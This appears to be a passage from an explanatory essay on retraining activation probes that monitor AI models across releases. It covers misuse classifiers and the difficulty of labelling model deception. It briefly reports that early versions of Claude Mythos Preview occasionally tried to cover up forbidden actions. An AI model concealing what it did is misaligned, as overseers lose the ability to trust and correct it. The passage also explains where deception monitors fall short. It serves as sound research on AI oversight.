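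System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, give less detail. In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes probes for three categories of cyber misuse, ranging from computer worms to the often legitimate search for vulnerabilities. Its account of these probes doesn't mention retraining. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, while its updated cyber safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. "The same safeguards" could mean the same rules with refitted classifiers or the unchanged classifiers. Anthropic could settle the question by naming the checkpoint on which it trained each probe.

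### When labels are cheap and when they are missing

There is a strong case for retraining a probe at every release when its labels depend only on the text. A request for help with a biological weapon is dangerous whichever model receives it, so the developer can run the old labelled prompts through the new model and fit the probe again. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes of this kind on about 70,000 prompts. Claude models wrote all the prompts, guided by a list of permitted and forbidden content, so even the original labels were fairly cheap to produce.

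Synthetic examples can work for broader properties too. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports an average AUC above 0.91 on real conversations for probes trained only on synthetic ones. Retraining can still take a lot of resources if the prompts are very long. At Google, training a probe took 22 times the resources when the data included prompts of up to a million tokens, although a better probe design achieved similar accuracy when trained only on short prompts.

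Deception is much harder to label because the same false sentence can be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another. Old labels can't be reused without checking, and new examples may be extremely rare. Anthropic monitored early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and found clear attempts to cover up forbidden actions in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its coding tool. At that rate, collecting 100 examples would require screening more than 100 million transcripts. Anthropic found no clear cases in the final version, which leaves no examples from it to train a probe on. Examples collected this way would also include only deception that the existing monitors could detect.

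Researchers often use lies that a model is instructed to tell as a substitute for lies it tells for other reasons. Instructed lies are easy to produce and label, but the two kinds may differ. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, probes trained on instructed lies reached an AUC of 0.99 on further examples of the same kind, but only 0.73 on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Both results are for the original Qwen3-14B, before any training against probes, so an update can't explain the gap. Some of the gap may come from errors by the language model that labelled the MASK answers.

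A developer could also replay transcripts of an older model's deception through the new one. But the new model would then be reading about deception instead of deciding to deceive, so its activations might differ from those it has when it deceives. Realignment needs no new labels, but Duan didn't test it on deception, and checking the result would require real examples of deception from the new model. Without such examples, a low score from the old probe is weak evidence that the new model is being honest.
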